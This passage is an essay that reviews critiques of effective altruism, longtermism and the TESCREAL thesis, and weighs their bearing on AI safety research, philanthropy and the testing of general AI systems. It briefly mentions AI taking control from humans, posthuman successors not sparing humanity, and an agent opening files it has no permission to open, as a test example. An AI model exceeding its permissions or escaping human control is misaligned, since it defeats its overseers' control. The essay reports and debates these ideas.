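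The comparison works only if the doctor does not prolong the war. Economists have offered evidence, which McMahan himself finds "quite forceful", that aid can help dictators stay in power by keeping discontent manageable and freeing their money for weapons. AI safety would have the same problem if safety teams made dangerous companies look responsible enough to carry on.

Longtermists also have less excuse than other effective altruists for dismissing radical politics as unlikely to succeed. Pettigrew notes that they already accept tiny chances of an enormous benefit, which is what revolutionaries offer too. He suggests that they learn from liberation movements, which have imagined other ways to organise society and sometimes built small working versions. Oxford Public Philosophy's *The Poverty of Effective Altruism* quotes a foreword in which Srinivasan complains that effective altruists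 have treated such movements as "negative examples".

Crary argued in 2021 that effective altruists concentrate on the immediate effects of particular acts because their view of morality looks plausible only when applied to such effects. Their turn to AI fits this diagnosis badly, because trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened is very far from concentrating on immediate effects.

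### Choosing when money is short

Someone who rejects utilitarian calculations still has to choose between good causes. Pettigrew discusses Singer's decision to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Carol Adams, another editor of the critical collection, thinks he was obviously right. Pettigrew doesn't know what the care cost, but an average British nursing home charges £800 a week, or about £200,000 over five years. By effective altruists' estimates, that sum would prevent the deaths of 50 children. He thinks Singer may have been entitled to spend the money on his mother, but that anyone who saw the figures would hesitate.

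Crary's account could help Singer notice things such as his mother's need, what he owed her, and perhaps why children die for lack of a few thousand pounds, but he couldn't use it to work out how many deaths outweigh a son's duty. A foundation would have the same difficulty choosing between two applicants for one grant, one fighting biased welfare software and the other testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons.

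Crary could fairly reply that judges and parliaments settle such conflicts without a common unit. But they usually ask how many people each option would help and by how much, and she says little about when that should decide the matter. Richard Yetter Chappell is harsher in his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), complaining that the contributors describe what activist groups have lost but never seriously compare it with what others have gained.

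### Why rank AI above climate change?

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary extends her argument to existential risk. Longtermists hold that every additional happy person makes the world better, whereas many people feel that what matters is how well people live, regardless of how many there are. Crary takes neither side, because she thinks the question of a population's value in the abstract is empty.

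Crary's practical example is climate change. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. MacAskill's "best guess" is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. Crary finds this way of thinking callous. People are already dying and losing their homes because of climate change, and if extinction is what counts, even warming that killed billions but spared a few small groups would look like the lesser problem.

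Crary also objects on the longtermists' own terms. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to endanger humanity indirectly, through political instability that raises the risk of other disasters. Crary reasonably asks why an indirect danger should be less urgent. If the 1 in 1,000 covers only the direct danger, it understates how much cutting emissions would reduce existential risk.

Her moral objection does not by itself reverse the ranking, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. At Ord's figure of 1 in 10, an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion of them would mean 800 million expected deaths. (This somewhat overstates Ord's estimate, since some existential catastrophes leave people alive.) If climate change were to kill 50 million people without threatening the species, AI would be 16 times as deadly on Ord's figure, but only about a sixth as deadly at a 1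 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The ranking therefore depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, which Crary does not estimate.

Longtermists can add that AI safety has received far less money than climate policy, so an extra pound may achieve more if it goes to AI safety. That is a reason to spend the next pound there, but not to care less about people who die from heat or flooding.

Crary suspects that AI gets priority because it looks like a problem that longtermists' favoured tools could solve. On climate, she says, Ord and MacAskill consider only remedies such as clean energy, geoengineering and international emissions agreements, which fit existing economic arrangements. MacAskill did write that solving climate change requires "companies like Shell to go out of business", but she dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits.

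### Fearing AI without utilitarianism

Longtermists can argue from other moral starting points. Greaves and MacAskill contend that even someone who believes in rights and personal freedom should act for the far future when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is modest and no serious wrong is involved. Crary would still object, because Greaves and MacAskill measure the stakes from an impartial standpoint. Ord also appeals to a debt to earlier generations, who built what people today have inherited and could pass on. This argument is close to Crary's own concern with history and what people owe one another, and her criticism of abstract judgement hardly applies to it.

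Many people fear AI for more ordinary reasons. A mother who hears that companies may lose control of their systems, and that her children could die as a result, can be afraid without calculating total wellbeing. Crary's moral philosophy gives her no reason to feel safer. Crary describes the danger that worries longtermists as AI "unaligned with liberal values", but alignment researchers fear something more basic, that a system will not do what its makers intend.

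Crary's political argument could still lead the mother to support laws that restrain the companies, rather than trust them to find a technical fix. Some of the most alarmed people in AI safety already hold that view. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a global ban, which would change the industry's economic arrangements.

### Who controls the money?

Crary's complaint about philanthropy does not depend on her theory of value. She objects that large foundations decide for themselves what counts as good and answer to no voters, while their tax exemptions cost the public money that voters could have directed. In animal advocacy, she says, effective altruism's ratings groups act as "king-makers", and advocates who disagree often keep quiet for fear of alienating funders. She cites a 2021 estimate that donors had pledged a total of $46 billion to effective altruism, and a more cautious 2022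 estimate of $30 billion from MacAskill.

Torres also argues that the movement is poorly accountable even to its own members. For example, Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought an Oxfordshire mansion for $18.5 million, and Torres says most of the community found out only because Torres tweeted about it.

The general complaint applies equally to the Gates and Ford foundations, and would apply to a foundation that funded only research on discrimination by AI. It is a good argument for public oversight or for governments to fund safety research, but it is not evidence that the foundations have chosen the wrong danger.

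On 18 September 2026 Torres warned that Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. The company filed to go public on 26 October. Each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), so very large gifts are likely. Given the early ties between the company and the movement, some of the money may well go to causes that effective altruists favour. But Torres treats this as settled, although the pledges do not commit the co-founders to giving to effective altruists.

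The filing bears more directly on Crary's worry about power without accountability. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their joint company, and they can give away their equity without losing that vote. They could therefore choose which causes receive the money while keeping much of their control over the company that earned it, and public shareholders would have almost no say.

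## Is AI safety part of one ideology descended from eugenics?

Gebru and Torres think the donors' beliefs matter a great deal, whereas Crary's objection to unaccountable money would hold whatever the donors believed. In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations are trying to build AGI. They answer that the moral outlook behind the goal is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and they argue that seven ideologies carried that outlook into the AI industry.

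Two of the seven are effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, defines the other five roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
- Extropianism: people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds very unlike today's.
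- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reach true beliefs and make better decisions.

### From eugenics to AGI

The argument begins with eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025), summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, divides into two waves. The first began in the Victorian era with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to encourage some people to have children and prevent others from doing so. It declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to improve people within a single generation.

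Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Globaia, an organisation that adapted the paper for general readers, dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres tie the other six ideologies closely to transhumanism, and so trace all seven back to Galton.

Gebru and Torres also find the same people in several of the seven ideologies. Bostrom, for example, helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, four years before he introduced the concept of existential risk. They place Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in more than one ideology too.

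On this account, these people share a picture of the future that resembles religious belief about the end of the world, in which superintelligence will bring something close to paradise or, if it goes wrong, doom. Jaiswal reports the paper's claim that current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle, and that this has motivated much of the research on AGI.

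Some of the evidence for influence is good. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, which describes him telling a friend at Princeton in 2007 about *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The profile also describes Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and rationalism. But *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) goes too far in claiming that every major company racing towards superintelligence "directly emerged" from the movement. Meta began as a social network, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

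The charge of inherited prejudice is harder to assess. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute Gebru founded, says that racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, the paper cites a preoccupation with IQ, offensive statements by leading figures, and their support for the work of Charles Murray, whom it associates with scientific racism. Such statements reflect badly on the people who made them and on colleagues who let them pass, but they don't show how common these attitudes are among the thousands of people who work on AI.

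### What an idea's ancestry can show

Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to test whether algorithms discriminate against Black patients. His belief in eugenics is no reason to reject their findings. Similarly, a forecast that people will lose control of advanced AI is right or wrong depending on how the systems behave, even if some of the first people to make it hoped to live for ever.

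The philosopher Seth Lazar finds the TESCREAL genealogy polemical and complains that it leaves out other strands of AI's history. AI safety also has ancestors outside that genealogy, including the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose arguments did not depend on a posthuman future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of efforts to prevent AI from destroying humanity, goes back to Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, which is very close to what researchers now call alignment.

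Transhumanists' preoccupations have also changed. A Mindplex interviewer who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010 told Torres that people in those circles talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements, and did not seem to talk much about sacrificing nearly everybody for imaginary future people. Torres agreed, but traced the longtermist idea of humanity's "potential" to Bostrom's work in 2002.

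A field's intellectual ancestry may still explain what it overlooks. People who admire intelligence above other qualities may assume that a more intelligent machine would solve the world's problems. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, attributes a view like this to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says that if you solve intelligence you can solve everything else. Jaiswal replies that hunger and war do not persist simply for lack of intelligence, and that ending them takes cooperation and political change. A safety researcher with Hassabis's outlook might spend years studying whether a machine will obey its owner and very little time on whether the owner should have so much power. This is a claim about what the field studies, so it can be tested against evidence.

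### Why put doomers and accelerationists in one camp?

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for Truthdig, Torres argues that "doomers", who want to stop AI, and "boosters", who want to speed it up, both come from the TESCREAL bundle. In Torres's account, both hope that posthumans will spread through the universe, but they disagree about how likely the attempt is to kill everyone first. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

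Brennan accepts part of this argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of sick children. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and equal laws would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

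The TESCREAL grouping does not help a legislator decide whether to halt the training of larger models, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen would give her opposite advice. It is more useful to someone who wonders whether posthumans should exist at all, since both men take the answer for granted and hardly anyone has asked the public. Many participants in the debate belong to neither camp. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides.

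Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, has said he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and the transhumanist James Hughes call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible doctrines. An extropian who distrusts all government, for instance, has little in common with a longtermist who wants a treaty to restrict AI.

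Torres replies to sceptics of the acronym that it is simply a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, and that a "TESCREAList" is anyone who accepts that worldview. Gebru and Torres say in the paper that these ideologies drive the race for AGI even though many people who work on AGI do not hold them. This is a fair answer to Habryka, since a worldview can spread without anyone joining all seven movements. But it means that critics cannot call a safety researcher a TESCREAList just because she has connections to effective altruism, and have to find out whether she accepts the worldview.

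Brennan also says that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, such as how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. That is largely true of extinction, which almost every moral view condemns, but two people with identical forecasts can still disagree about whether posthumans are desirable. Brennan partly concedes this a few pages later, concluding that the dispute is entirely about what utopia should look like.

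### Does alignment mean building a posthuman utopia?

In *AI Safety, Explained*, published in September 2026, Torres argues that the ultimate aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", broadly favour human extinction. In Torres's account, an existential catastrophe is any event that prevents a cosmic civilisation of digital posthumans. Alignment means making sure that superintelligence does not cause such a catastrophe, so an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman utopia, where Torres expects biological humans to die out.

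Bostrom's original definition supports Torres's account of existential catastrophe. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include machines, so a future in which thriving digital minds replaced humans might not count as a catastrophe. He also used the word "crunches" for existential risks in which people survive but can never become posthuman. But the definition also covers the case in which everyone dies and nothing replaces them, and a person can want to prevent that without wanting anything posthuman.

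Torres's conclusion about alignment is less convincing. Preserving a possibility does not bring it about, just as parents who keep their daughter healthy preserve her chance of becoming a pianist without making her one. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* also defines alignment more narrowly, as behaviour that fits a particular entity's values. A system aligned with a government that had outlawed human enhancement would help to enforce the ban. One aligned with a dictator might keep him in power for ever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

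The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes an even more modest view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), writing that alignment is "not about loving humanity" but about robust, reasonable compliance. An engineer with that aim might give an AI agent a programming task and count how often it opens files it has no permission to open. A transhumanist and a Catholic would interpret the result the same way. Barak says his view is not widely agreed on, so he cannot speak for the whole field. Torres is describing the field's traditional aims, but those call for very different research from Barak's definition.

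Yudkowsky is the best example of what Torres has in mind, since he has hoped for a "glorious transhumanist future". Yet MIRI, the institute he founded, can make its case without that hope. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, bases the case on the same forecast of extinction as his book with Soares. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought 10 per cent was a reasonable figure for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. Finding Yudkowsky's utopia repellent doesn't settle whether the forecast is right.

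In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres separates creating posthumans from replacing humanity with them, a distinction the shorter argument does not make clear. Torres grants that some people want only to create posthumans, but calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible, because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and used up resources.

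This prediction is close to the one that frightens Yudkowsky. Torres and Yudkowsky both expect that beings who are far more capable than humans and don't need them would probably not let them survive. If this reasoning justifies condemning digital posthumans, it also justifies fearing a superintelligence that nobody can control. The two also want similar policies. Brennan notes that Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research.

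### What safety researchers believe and study

Dan Hendrycks (2026), a prominent safety researcher, shares some of Torres's alarm. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Ten months earlier, in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) had made a related accusation against Musk, Thiel and other technology leaders who see replacing humans with digital posthumans as progress. Hendrycks's warning suggests that Torres did not invent this outlook. AI safety is also hard to treat as a single ideology when one of its researchers regards that outlook as a danger to humanity.

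AI safety did develop in a small community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk were foundational to the field. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that the community's recruitment and its research reinforced each other. Shared blind spots could last a long time there, because a newcomer who learns from a forum which problems matter, and then wins a prize for working on one of them, has little reason to look elsewhere.

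Academic research on AI safety looks broader. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a wide range of work on practical problems in current systems, such as models that fail when someone slightly alters their input. This method favours work published in journals and at conferences, while much of the writing about existential risk appears on forums and company websites. The two studies may therefore both be right about different parts of the field. Neither shows how many safety researchers are utilitarians.

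*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) provides some evidence that the field has neglected present harms. It counts work on bias, misinformation and privacy as part of AI safety, but says people have historically treated this work as marginal. It recommends judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits. An inheritance from eugenics is one possible explanation for the neglect. A more ordinary one is that other researchers, including Gebru, were already studying present harms under the name of AI ethics, while people worried about extinction built a separate field because few others took them seriously.

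### Can anyone test a system that is meant to do everything?

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which is the stronger part of their case and does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. If a hospital wants software to transcribe doctors' notes, testers can collect recordings with different accents, drug names and background noise, agree on an acceptable error rate, and rule out other uses. A company that sells a system meant for any task cannot specify these test conditions and limits, so nobody can design tests that settle what the system should and should not do.

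It is also unclear what would count as success because, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out, the companies do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which would be very hard to turn into a safety test. Jaiswal adds that the datasets behind such systems are so large that builders are less likely to document or understand their contents. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

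Companies can reply that they test general systems for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and that regulators could approve a system one use at a time. These tests are useful, but they provide little evidence about uses that nobody thought to check. Systems built for a narrow purpose can also be dangerous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-design software proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours when they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

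The same argument is a much bigger problem for some people in AI safety than for others. It is awkward for a company that calls itself safety-minded while building the most general system it can. Gebru and Torres accuse such companies of using the language of safety to escape blame for unsafe products. Yudkowsky, however, can agree that nobody knows how to make AGI safe without contradicting himself, because he does not want anyone to build it.

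Some other critics of AGI make their case without tracing it to eugenics. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, encourages bad science and makes choices about values look purely technical. They ask researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several kinds of goal at once and give more people a say in choosing them.
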